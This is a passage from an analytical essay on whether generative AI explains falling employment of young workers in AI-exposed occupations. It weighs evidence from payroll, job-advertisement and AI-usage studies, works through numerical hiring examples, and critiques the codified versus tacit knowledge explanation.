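The regression shows that the age difference is largest where automating use is common. But automating and complementary scores, like exposure scores, describe whole occupations, so they cannot by themselves explain why a 23-year-old accountant lost ground and a 45-year-old one did not.

Turnover is one possible reason, since an equal cut in hiring shrinks the youngest group first. In the earlier hypothetical firm, the juniors' loss after three years was about two and a half times the seniors'. In the March 2025 regression, the estimate for the youngest age group is about 12 times that for workers in their forties. The comparison is rough because the example's turnover rates are only illustrative, but it suggests that turnover is not the whole explanation.

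Junior and senior workers in the same occupation must therefore differ in some other way. They may do different tasks or bring different kinds of knowledge to the job.

A survey provides tentative evidence that AI can do more of what junior workers do. Anthropic (2026), in its June report on the Index, linked about 9,700 Claude users' answers to records of how they used it. Early-career workers gave higher estimates than other workers of the share of their work that AI could do, and were the most worried about losing their jobs. These are the opinions of people who already use Claude regularly, and early-career users may work in different occupations from older ones. Still, the survey has data on individual workers, which an occupation's score does not provide.

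### When automation adds jobs

Employment can rise even in an occupation where AI takes over much of the work. When a task takes less labor, the product usually becomes cheaper, and customers may buy more of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in a note that higher productivity can reduce or increase employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

Suppose a company builds websites and sells 100 of them a year. Each site takes 100 hours of labor at $50 an hour, so it costs $5,000, and the year's sites take 10,000 hours. AI then does the work that used to take 40 of the 100 hours. If we ignore the cost of the AI and assume the company passes on the whole saving, a site now costs $3,000.

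| Sites sold after the price cut | Hours of work a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000 | −40% |
| 130 | 7,800 | −22% |
| 167 | about 10,000 | none |
| 200 | 12,000 | +20% |

The company needs more labor than before only if sales rise by more than two-thirds. Economists call demand elastic when it changes by a larger percentage than the price does. Demand for websites might be elastic if lower prices bring in small businesses that could never afford one. Demand for tax returns is less elastic, because a firm has to file them whatever they cost and has no use for extra ones.

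Demand alone can't explain the age difference either, because junior and senior web developers work on the same sites for the same customers. But it can when juniors and seniors also do different tasks. Suppose each group did 50 of the original 100 hours per site, and AI takes over 40 of the juniors' hours and none of the seniors'. If sales rise from 100 to 130 sites a year, juniors' work falls from 5,000 hours a year to 1,300, while seniors' work rises from 5,000 to 6,500. Even if sales double, juniors have only 2,000 hours of work, while seniors have 10,000. The same automation could therefore reduce junior employment and increase senior employment within one occupation, even if total employment grew.

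If AI is behind the pattern, the 9.8-point difference reflects both how much work AI took over and how customers had responded by June 2026. Customers might respond more in time, so the regression does not measure a fixed effect of automation.

The same reasoning applies to complementary use. If AI helps a company's web developers work faster but sales stay the same, the company needs fewer of them, even though they all work closely with the AI. Employment growth alone therefore does not show whether AI has replaced workers' judgment or helped them.

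Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that technology complements labor most strongly when it leads to new products and services that need people. Anthropic's data only partly capture this effect, because the Index matches conversations to a list of existing tasks.

### What a conversation can reveal

The labels are based only on the conversation, so they do not always match what happens at work. Most feedback loops involve coding, particularly debugging, where the user runs the program and reports each new error. Handa and colleagues count this as automation, though the user may spend an afternoon on it and need to know how to run and test the program. People may also edit Claude's output after the chat. The researchers note that the true share of complementary use could therefore be higher than 57%.

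A deeper problem for a study of junior workers is that the labels describe how the user works with Claude, while a firm's hiring depends on everyone who might have done the work. Suppose a senior developer drafts a web page with Claude and improves it over several rounds. Anthropic would label this complementary, which it is for the senior developer. But if a junior colleague used to write those drafts, AI has replaced the junior's work. Similarly, a manager who asks Claude to check a calculation may no longer need an assistant to check it.

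Using AI to automate tasks can also benefit the person who delegates them. In Anthropic's survey, the users who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be too optimistic, but it makes sense that someone who can hand over tedious work would feel differently from someone whose job consisted of that work.

Some of these users are not at work, either. Handa and colleagues kept any conversation that might involve an occupational task, and found that 23% of these were not for work. A person planning a diet adds to the figures for dietitians. A student who has Claude solve a geometry problem adds an automating conversation to the occupation with the most similar task. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by February 2026 personal use made up 42% of conversations on Claude's website and coursework another 12%. Users also come from around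 the world, while the ADP sample covers only the United States.

The balance between the two types of use also shifts quickly. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that directive use rose from 27% to 39% of conversations in eight months. Anthropic's January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, found that complementary use was back to just over half of conversations on the website by November 2025. The trade publication PPC Land puts the share at 52% that month and 53% in February 2026.

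Some of these shifts have more to do with users and products than with occupations. People who have used Claude for at least six months iterate more and delegate less than newer users, so an increase in new users can raise the automating share even if nobody's job has changed. Coding has also been moving from the website, where people tend to work alongside Claude, to automated workflows in the API.

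The same kind of task can look like collaboration in one product and delegation in another. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works through longer tasks on its own. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that did so contained a single human request.

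Timing makes it harder to tell cause from effect. The employment changes start in November 2022, but the conversations behind the March 2025 scores date from December 2024, when employment of young workers in exposed occupations had already been falling for some time. The same correlation could have appeared whether firms hired fewer juniors because AI was automating tasks, or stopped hiring them for some other reason and then gave the leftover work to AI.

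### Repair workers, nurses and chief executives

Many of the occupations the study lists as examples of automation are plausible. In the March 2025 data, accountants and receptionists have some of the highest automating scores. Customer service representatives appear among the examples in the later releases, which fits Anthropic's finding that automated help with payments and billing is common in its API data.

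The complementary examples are more surprising. In the March 2025 data, the group with the highest complementary scores includes general maintenance and repair workers, along with registered nurses, wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, and chief executives. One likely explanation for the repair workers is that householders ask Claude how to fix a leaking tap, and that this counts as learning. Anthropic found that personal questions about home maintenance increased between November 2025 and February 2026.

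These cases matter because the groups are meant to show what happens to employment when AI complements workers. Nurses and maintenance workers are large occupations in the ADP sample. If hospitals hired more young nurses because they had more patients, employment of young workers in the high-complementary group would rise, whether or not nurses used Claude.

A different problem is that some of the gain for workers in their forties may simply reflect growth in management jobs, which people rarely hold at 23. Chief executives have some of the highest complementary scores in both sets of data, and they are also the largest occupation in the sample's most exposed quintile, ahead of customer service representatives. A firm usually has one chief executive, so the category must include many people most of us wouldn't call chief executives. The later examples also include marketing managers and managers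 of computer systems.

Some occupations also switch between automating and complementary from one data release to another. Supervisors of office staff are among the most automating examples in the March 2025 release and among the most complementary in the later ones. This could reflect a real change in how people use AI for such work, or just the addition of API data and a different mix of users.

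Scores are least reliable where people seldom use Claude. The average occupation in the lowest fifth of complementary scores accounts for 0.01% of conversations, compared with 0.09% in the next fifth and 0.33% to 0.47% in the top three. Many conversations in the low groups also fit neither type of use. So the occupations at the bottom of the complementary ranking are mostly ones where people hardly use AI, rather than ones where they use it in a less complementary way.

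The ranking of occupations by automating score has a similar weakness. Average use rises from 0.05% of conversations in the lowest group to 0.73% in the highest. More than a fifth of the occupations with enough conversations to analyze have a score of zero, so the researchers had to merge the two lowest groups.

To see whether this affects the result, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing occupations with no recorded Claude use and the fifth of the rest with the least use. The patterns for both types of use were similar to before, so the decline in automating occupations probably doesn't come only from comparing office jobs with jobs that AI barely touches. But the comparison still includes occupations with many conversations from people who don't do the job. To find out whether automation affects juniors differently, researchers would need to know who uses AI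 within a firm and whose work it replaces.

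## Routine tasks and the division of work between juniors and seniors

Junior and senior accountants have the same exposure score, but they usually do different tasks. The most common explanation for the employment gap is based on this difference: AI has taken over what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call "checkable, process-intensive tasks", which beginners used to do. They raise this only as a possibility, and payroll data can't confirm it because the data include job titles but not tasks.

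The argument has four premises:

1. A job is a bundle of tasks, some routine and some that need judgment.
2. Firms give newcomers more of the routine tasks, especially those that a colleague can easily check.
3. AI does routine, checkable tasks better than it does the rest.
4. Experienced workers can direct AI and catch its mistakes, which makes them more valuable.

If all four are true, a firm that uses AI needs fewer newcomers and at least as many experienced people.

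Few economists would dispute that jobs are bundles of tasks, and most people who have started work in an office will recognize the claim that newcomers do the routine ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, give debugging code and reviewing legal documents as examples of beginners' work. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, in their review for the Stanford institute SIEPR, mention routine research, analysis and writing. These descriptions are plausible, but they don't come from records of how juniors spend their hours.

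A task is checkable when finding a mistake takes much less time than doing the work. Suppose a junior developer needs three hours to write a set of software tests, and a senior colleague needs 20 minutes to see whether they are right. Because checking is so quick, the task is safe to give to a beginner or to AI. A decision about which customers to drop is harder to check, since it may take a year to find out whether it was a good one.

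Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. A firm that works this way mainly needs people who can plan and exercise judgment. Seniors do more of that work now, but the finding doesn't show that a developer two years out of college couldn't do it.

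### An imaginary team of five

Suppose a team needs 100 hours of routine work and 100 hours of judgment a week. A junior supplies 30 routine hours and 10 hours of judgment, and a senior supplies 10 and 30. If the team employs J juniors and S seniors, then:

30J + 10S = 100 (routine)

10J + 30S = 100 (judgment)

The solution is 2.5 juniors and 2.5 seniors, as an average over many such teams. If AI takes over half the routine work, the routine total drops to 50, and the same output requires 0.6 juniors and 3.1 seniors. The table shows a few variations.

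| | Routine hours | Judgment hours | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AI does half the routine work | 50 | 100 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| The same, and output quadruples | 200 | 400 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| AI does half the judgment work instead | 100 | 50 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| AI does half of both | 50 | 50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When AI does half the routine work, total hours fall by a quarter and the team shrinks from 5 people to 3.75. But the number of juniors falls by 75%, while the number of seniors rises by 25%. The juniors no longer on the team also did about 19 hours of its judgment work, so the team needs more seniors to cover those hours.

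Output would have to quadruple to bring back the lost junior jobs. That would require a very large increase in demand, and there is little sign of one in software so far. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that developers who adopted every generation of AI coding tools recorded 180% more code changes but published only 30% more releases, or finished versions of a program. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, which slows releases. If the imaginary team's output grew by 30%, it would employ 0.8 juniors and 4.1 seniors.

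This result depends heavily on the premise that AI does routine work best, as the last two rows of the table show. If AI did half of both kinds of work, juniors and seniors would lose the same share of their work. The premise may not hold for long. According to Anthropic's report, the best models can now complete software tasks that would take a person hours, and the estimated value of the average Claude Code task, judged by what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27% in seven months. As AI takes on more demanding work, more experienced people should, by the same reasoning, lose ground too.

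The example also assumes that juniors can't take on more judgment work. That is probably too strict, since a firm could respond to AI by giving them more of it. The next table keeps the 40-hour week and the 50 remaining routine hours but changes how juniors divide their time. For now, it assumes that an hour of a junior's judgment work is as good as an hour of a senior's.

| Junior's week (routine / judgment) | Juniors | Seniors |
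|---|---|---|
| 30 / 10 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 20 / 20 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 15 / 25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If juniors spend 25 hours a week on judgment, the team needs as many juniors as before but only half as many seniors. This is the opposite of what the Stanford study found, even though AI has taken over the same work.

Juniors may not be good at the extra work, however. If a junior's extra 15 hours of judgment are worth only half as much as a senior's, the team needs 1.8 juniors and 2.3 seniors. The routine-task argument therefore holds only if firms cannot or do not move juniors into harder work quickly enough to make up for the work AI takes away.

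### Junior and senior jobs at firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger, both at Harvard, tested a version of this argument by comparing firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Their data come from Revelio Labs, which collects LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The latest version of the study, from May 2026, covers about 281,000 US firms and 65 million workers from 2015 to early 2025.

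In this study, "junior" refers to a person's job level, which depends only partly on age. Revelio sorts positions into seven levels, using the job itself and the person's work history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the two lowest levels as junior and the other five as senior, so a 40-year-old in an entry-level job can be a junior.

"Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change" counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. The researchers first searched nearly 200 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", and found about 603,000. They then used a language model to pick out the advertisements for integrators, which left about 132,000. These came from 10,433 firms, which made up 3.7% of the total but had 16% of the employment.

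To check the measure of adoption, the researchers looked at how people described their own jobs on LinkedIn. By late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms, so the measure seems to pick up some real use of AI and not just ambitious advertising.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms. At adopters, it began to fall in early 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and this continued with no visible break after ChatGPT came out.

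The researchers also compared junior with senior employment inside each firm, then compared that difference between adopters and other firms in the same industry. This removes the effect of anything that affects a firm's whole staff, such as losing a big customer. On this measure, junior employment again fell by about 9%. The decline was greatest in occupations highly exposed to AI. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% in these occupations relative to the least exposed ones, after accounting for the same difference at non-adopters. Senior employment in the highly exposed occupations kept rising.

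As in the Stanford study, most of the change came from hiring. From 2023 on, adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter, relative to other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a drop of about 80%, but they calculate that percentage from an average of 5.06 junior hires, which appears to cover all firms in the sample. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their drop was probably closer to 25%.

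The routine-task argument does not explain why juniors from mid-ranking universities lost the most, while those from the most and least selective ones lost less. Perhaps firms give the three groups different work or pay them differently, but we can't tell from the study.

### What happened to the tasks in junior job advertisements

Employment figures cannot show whether AI took over juniors' tasks, so Hosseini and Lichtinger studied job advertisements. They used a language model to match about 355,000 advertisements from 1,000 firms to tasks in the O*NET database. They then compared how often each task appeared before and after ChatGPT's release, separately for junior and senior jobs.

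A task's growth is the change in its share of advertisements divided by the average of its earlier and later shares. For example, a task that fell from 20% of junior advertisements to 15% would have a growth rate of about −29%. In junior advertisements, tasks one standard deviation more exposed to AI declined by about 4 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was 15 to 17 points. Senior advertisements showed no such decline.

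This is the most direct evidence that exposed tasks are leaving junior jobs. The researchers compared tasks within the same firm and occupation, so a shift toward other occupations can't explain the result. But the evidence is not strong, because the estimates for juniors are significant only at the 10% level. The difference between juniors and seniors just passes the usual 5% threshold in one version of the analysis and just misses it in another. A firm can also stop mentioning a task in its advertisements even though its new hires still do it.

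Hosseini and Lichtinger then checked whether harder work was moving down to juniors, the change that would save junior jobs in the imaginary team. They identified tasks that had appeared mostly in senior job advertisements before ChatGPT and tested whether these became more common in junior advertisements at adopting firms. The estimates were close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative, but they are too uncertain to rule out a shift about as large as the loss of exposed tasks.

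They also used Anthropic's usage data to check whether AI automates junior work in particular. Automation accounted for more than half of classified conversations in mostly junior occupations and about 40% in mostly senior ones. The pattern held within broad groups of occupations too. This fits the argument, but it compares different occupations, such as data-entry clerks and managers, and doesn't show how a junior accountant's work differs from a senior one's.

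*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of US job advertisements, concludes that AI does not simply move demand up or down the career ladder. The study scored each advertisement by how many of its tasks AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, the average score fell. Firms hiring for different jobs accounted for 52% of the fall, and another 39% came from firms rewriting jobs within the same occupation, industry and level of seniority.

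The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, doubts that AI has hit juniors in particular. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* attributes the youngest band's decline to workers aging out of it during a hiring slowdown that affected all ages but was steepest in exposed occupations, and cites job advertisements as evidence. This is a good objection to studies that sort workers by age, but it has less force against Hosseini and Lichtinger, who sort them by seniority. Juniors don't leave the junior group just by turning 26, and promotions out of it hardly changed. A general cut in hiring would still have reduced junior staff faster because juniors leave more often, but it should also have slowed the growth of senior staff, which didn't happen.

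### How adopters differ from other firms

This research is hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do are unusual. The adopters averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About a quarter of them were in the information sector, which includes software and media, compared with 6% of the others. Nearly half of their juniors worked in occupations highly exposed to AI, about twice the share elsewhere. A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic could therefore have reduced junior employment at adopters even if none of them had used AI.

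Hosseini and Lichtinger have several answers to this. Their comparison of juniors with seniors accounts for industry-wide trends that affect juniors, and it gives about the same result. Junior employment at adopters also did not rise unusually fast before 2023, which it should have done if the later fall were only the end of a boom. Finally, they found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to surprise changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021. This test is less convincing because rates rose faster in 2022 and 2023 than at any time in that period.

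The timing is also odd, because junior employment at adopting firms started falling in the first quarter of 2023, before most of them had advertised for an integrator. In the main comparison, a firm counts as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for one in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers saw ChatGPT, expected AI to take over junior work and cut hiring in advance, but they cannot test this with their data. If they are right, expectations about AI caused some of the early decline, and hiring could recover if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

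A second comparison handles timing better by aligning firms on the date each first advertised for an integrator. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. A slump that hit all technology firms at once would be less likely to produce this pattern. But a firm might advertise for an integrator as part of a larger reorganization that would have reduced junior hiring anyway.

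Brynjolfsson and colleagues see comparisons of this kind as promising, but they warn about these problems and about effects that spread between firms. If an adopter turns away a graduate who then joins a firm without AI, junior employment falls at one firm and rises at the other, so the comparison counts the same person twice and exaggerates the effect. However, many firms whose staff use AI never advertise for an integrator, so the study counts them as non-adopters, which should make the measured effect too small.

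Evidence from Denmark also gives reason for doubt. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Both results could be correct, because encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's processes around AI. Still, if AI use inside firms caused the decline, we would expect some difference between Danish firms that encouraged it and those that did not.

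### The call-center study

Some of the best-known research on AI at work seems to show the opposite. Brynjolfsson himself, with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer service agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies in customer chats, which agents could use or ignore. Because the rollout was gradual, the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet.

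The assistant raised productivity by 14 to 15% on average and by 34% for novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* reports that the effects were minimal for the most experienced agents.

When three companies introduced an early AI coding assistant, less experienced developers used it more and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26% among 4,867 developers. Junior developers accounted for most of that gain, while seniors who already knew their firm's code sped up little or not at all.

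If AI helps beginners most, firms might want more of them. Suppose an experienced agent costs $24 an hour and handles three calls in that time, or $8 a call. A novice costs $18 an hour and handles two, or $9 a call. If AI makes the novice 34% faster and does nothing for the experienced agent, the novice handles 2.68 calls an hour at about $6.70 each, so a call center that preferred experienced agents should now prefer novices.

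### How a more productive novice can lose a job

The call-center study measured how much work people did in jobs they already had, so its results can't predict how many people the firm will hire next. If 100 novices handle a fixed number of simple calls and each becomes 34% faster, the firm needs only 75 of them. Their higher productivity leads to more jobs only if they take over experienced agents' calls or customers bring in more business.

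The study also could not show what happens when AI handles a call alone, because a person handled every conversation with the assistant's help. If software later answers all questions about forgotten passwords, the novices who used to answer them will not benefit from being able to do it faster.

Hosseini and Lichtinger combine these possibilities in a mathematical model. It ranks tasks from simple to complex, with juniors doing everything below some level of complexity and seniors doing the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks and makes people faster at the others, juniors more than seniors. This affects the demand for junior labor in three ways:

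- **Displacement:** juniors lose the tasks that AI takes over, which always reduces demand for them.
- **Productivity:** juniors need fewer hours for each task they keep, which may or may not reduce demand.
- **Reallocation:** juniors take over some of the simpler senior tasks because AI has narrowed the gap in ability, which increases demand.

The productivity effect depends on how easily the firm can replace the results of one task with those of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when a firm needs tasks in fixed proportions, as when each car needs one engine and four wheels, and it is high when more of one task can make up for less of another. For a task that juniors keep, the model gives:

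hours after AI / hours before AI = ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the junior's productivity gain. The factor ρ is at most 1, and it is below 1 when the firm relies more on tasks that AI has made cheaper. For the call center's novices, who gained 34%, δ is 0.34.

| σ | Change in junior hours on a task they keep |
|---|---|
| 0 | −25% |
| 0.5 | −14% or lower |
| 1 | no increase |
| 2 | at most +34% |

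Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution in software between AI output and the human work that follows, such as review, is 0.25. This is not quite the same quantity as σ in this model, but it also suggests that more of one kind of work does little to replace another.

In the model, AI can help juniors more than seniors at every task juniors keep and still reduce the number of juniors a firm wants. This happens when AI takes over many junior tasks and few tasks move from seniors to juniors. But the model holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out the jobs that lower prices might create.

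### Who gains from AI agents

The early studies may also be out of date, because the tools have changed. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* points out that productivity research had mostly examined assistants that complete a line of code or answer questions. Such an assistant can help a beginner who doesn't know what to type next. An agent carries out a longer piece of work on its own, so someone has to describe the whole job and judge the result.

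Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied this change among tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary on Cursor's site, Schulz reports that junior developers were more likely to accept code from the editor's autocomplete feature, and senior developers from its agent. The company had expected less experienced people to accept more from the agent.

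The difference is modest. A developer with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code about 6% more often, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, from the engineering newsletter RDEL. If the average developer accepted half of the agent's edits, the more experienced one would accept 53%. The difference held when Sarkar compared people in similar roles and at similar levels of seniority.

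Developers who accept an agent's code do not necessarily produce more. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give the agent better instructions, judge its work more confidently, or have tasks that suit it better. Sarkar also found that they were more likely to ask for a plan before any code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes Sarkar as saying that agents may move programming toward "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents."

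Experience was not always an advantage. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 developers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. AI made the developers 19% slower, although they thought it had made them faster. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where the researchers work, later ran a follow-up with newer tools but reported selection problems, including in which tasks developers chose to submit (METR, 2026). The slowdown is therefore evidence about experts using the tools of early 2025 on code they knew very well, but only weak evidence about seniors who use agents now.

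Demirer and colleagues, whose data run to 2026, found that AI coding tools increased output more for less active developers than for very active developers. This looks like the call-center pattern, but a less active developer on GitHub may be a senior engineer who spends most of the week in meetings.

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code has the clearest results on expertise. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert, and whether the session succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests. Among sessions of similar type and value, novices met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate to expert. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for the other groups.

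A single request from an expert typically led to 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice. This supports the idea that experienced people get more out of AI, though longer output isn't necessarily better.

But the ratings describe a person's expertise in a particular task rather than over a career, so a senior engineer trying an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice in that session, and a young accountant who knows exactly how a set of accounts should balance can count as an expert. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. If the same is true of people at work, a 24-year-old with a working grasp of the job should get nearly as much from an agent as a colleague with 20 years' experience, and the main disadvantage would fall on people who have never done that kind of work.

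## Textbook knowledge and knowledge gained from experience

Two people can bring different knowledge to the same task. A new accountant checks a client's books against the rules. One with 20 years' experience does that too, but may also notice that this client's invoices look odd every December. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI has mainly acquired textbook knowledge, such as the rules, which is most of what a recent graduate has to offer. If so, juniors could lose ground even at firms that give them the same work as seniors.

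### What people can and cannot write down

In their summary of the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues define codified knowledge as formal, standardized and documented knowledge, which people can learn from courses, textbooks or written procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations.

Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1960s as part of a theory of scientific discovery, according to The Good Men Project, an online magazine. He observed that people know more than they can put into words. Most of us, for example, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

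A post on the blog Understanding Society, *technical knowledge* (2012), describes Tim, who repairs mining machinery. He has seen so many breakdowns that he knows which part to replace after a certain kind of failure, and what to try when the usual repair doesn't work. The mine owners depend on this knowledge, and the only way to reproduce it is for Tim to train another skilled repairer.

Some of what Tim knows would be easy to write down, though, such as which part to replace when the machine fails in a certain way. So tacit knowledge includes things that nobody has recorded as well as things that nobody can explain. The difference matters for AI because unrecorded knowledge becomes codified once a firm starts keeping detailed repair reports.

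### How the argument changed between versions

The argument starts from the fact that language models learn from text, which holds mostly codified knowledge. Young workers have recently finished their education and have little experience, so codified knowledge is most of what they can offer an employer. AI can therefore replace much of their contribution. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which AI lacks and which may become more valuable when codified knowledge is easy to get. For example, a lawyer who can get ten draft contracts in the time it used to take to get two can use good judgment about contracts more often.

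In an interview with Big Think, Brynjolfsson compared how AI learns to how people learn in college, by reading and studying codified examples. Senior employees know "tricks of the trade" that neither AI nor junior employees can learn on their own.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, made the strongest claim, that AI replaces codified knowledge "by nature of the model training process," as quoted in a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote only that AI may replace such knowledge disproportionately. They also widened the definition of codified knowledge to include insights that AI can extract from a company's digital data, and described tacit knowledge as tips and tricks that are "never digitized."

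This second change is important. In the August 2025 version, experienced workers are safe because they know things that schools don't teach, but in the November version that knowledge protects them only as long as it stays out of emails, call recordings and shared files.

The August 2026 revision keeps the idea that AI replaces digitized knowledge, and is more explicit that AI complements the tacit knowledge of senior employees. It also moves "process-intensive" tasks from the group that experienced workers do with AI's help, where the November 2025 version put them, to the group that AI may be taking from beginners. This may just be loose editing, since designing a process takes judgment and following one often doesn't. But it shows how easily a task can be reclassified when nobody has measured which kind of knowledge it needs.

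### Scoring 7,514 job titles

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this argument in the 2025 versions of the paper but did not test it. For the August 2026 revision, they built an index of how much each occupation relies on the two kinds of knowledge. They started with the 7,514 job titles in ADP's records, each with a short description. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model, to rate how much each job relies on codified knowledge, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (entirely). They asked about tacit knowledge in a separate query, so a job can score high on both, as a surgeon's presumably would.

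The researchers gave the model a guide to the distinction, which sorts 48 kinds of knowledge, activities and skills from the O*NET database into codified and tacit. The table shows some of them.

| | Codified | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mathematics, law, medicine, computers | Management, customer service, mechanics, psychology |
| Activities | Processing information, analyzing data | Resolving conflicts, coaching others, thinking creatively |
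| Skills | Programming, quality control analysis | Negotiation, persuasion, complex problem solving |

The researchers scored each occupation by averaging the scores of its titles, weighting each title equally however many people hold it. They rated an occupation high on a kind of knowledge if its score was above the average for the workforce in November 2022, and low otherwise. With two kinds of knowledge, this gave them four groups of occupations.

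Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified (textbook) knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Both results fit the argument, although the researchers call them "purely suggestive."

We can see how far they fit by working out what the argument implies for each of the four groups.

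| Occupation | Young workers | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| High codified, high tacit | Lose ground | Hold steady or gain |
| High codified, low tacit | Lose ground | Also lose ground, because they have little else to offer |
| Low codified, high tacit | Little effect | Little effect |
| Low codified, low tacit | Little effect | Little effect |

The result for young workers matches the table. The result for older workers is harder to interpret, because the argument implies faster growth only in high-tacit occupations where AI can also take over codified work, and the four groups are not sorted by AI exposure. A plumber's knowledge is largely tacit, but AI does little of a plumber's work, so a shortage of plumbers would raise employment in a high-tacit occupation for reasons unrelated to AI. A stronger test would be whether, among highly exposed occupations, experienced workers did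 better in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

The result for young workers may also add little to the study's main finding. Low-codified occupations probably include many of the cleaning, moving and machine-operating jobs in the least exposed quintile, and high-codified occupations probably include much of the office work in the most exposed. If the rankings by codified knowledge and by AI exposure largely overlap, growth would be slower in high-codified occupations whether or not codified knowledge was the reason.

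The researchers describe the index differently in the paper's main text. They base an occupation's codified score on how much formal education it requires and its tacit score on how much work experience and on-the-job training it requires, with O*NET's categories as a supplement. The appendix meant to give the details includes only the language model's ratings and none of these requirements, so it's unclear whether required education went into the codified score. This matters because a score based partly on education will automatically overlap with education, which is the control that weakens the study's results the most.

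### Customer service and programming

Customer service is a difficult case for this theory. The scoring guide classifies it as tacit knowledge because people learn it through practice, and does the same for handling complaints and looking for ways to help people. Yet customer service representatives are one of the study's leading examples of an occupation where young workers have lost ground.

This fits the theory if customer service also relies heavily on codified knowledge. Agents look up accounts, follow written procedures and record what they did, and the guide counts activities like these as codified. AI could then replace beginners, who know only the procedures, while agents who are good at calming angry customers keep their jobs. In the November 2025 version, employment of older customer service workers kept growing. But if the occupation scored low on codified knowledge, its young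 workers should have been safe. The appendix doesn't list scores for individual occupations, so readers can't check how customer service scored.

Marketing and sales managers' work depends on persuasion, negotiation and management, which the guide treats as tacit knowledge. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among the youngest of these managers, though by less than in software and customer service.

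Programming fits better. The guide classifies it as codified because people learn the syntax and logic from documentation. By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers continued to grow. Developers also have to work out why a system crashes only on Mondays, or which old code they can safely delete. The guide counts complex problem solving as tacit, so it makes sense that experience would protect older developers.

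However, the researchers wrote the guide after it was clear that AI could program well and that young programmers were struggling. People also learn a lot about programming through practice, and someone who drew up the same list in 2015 might have listed programming as a tacit skill. If we call knowledge codified because AI has mastered it, the theory will always seem right. To avoid this, researchers could use experts' ratings of occupations from before ChatGPT came out.

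### Can AI learn tacit knowledge?

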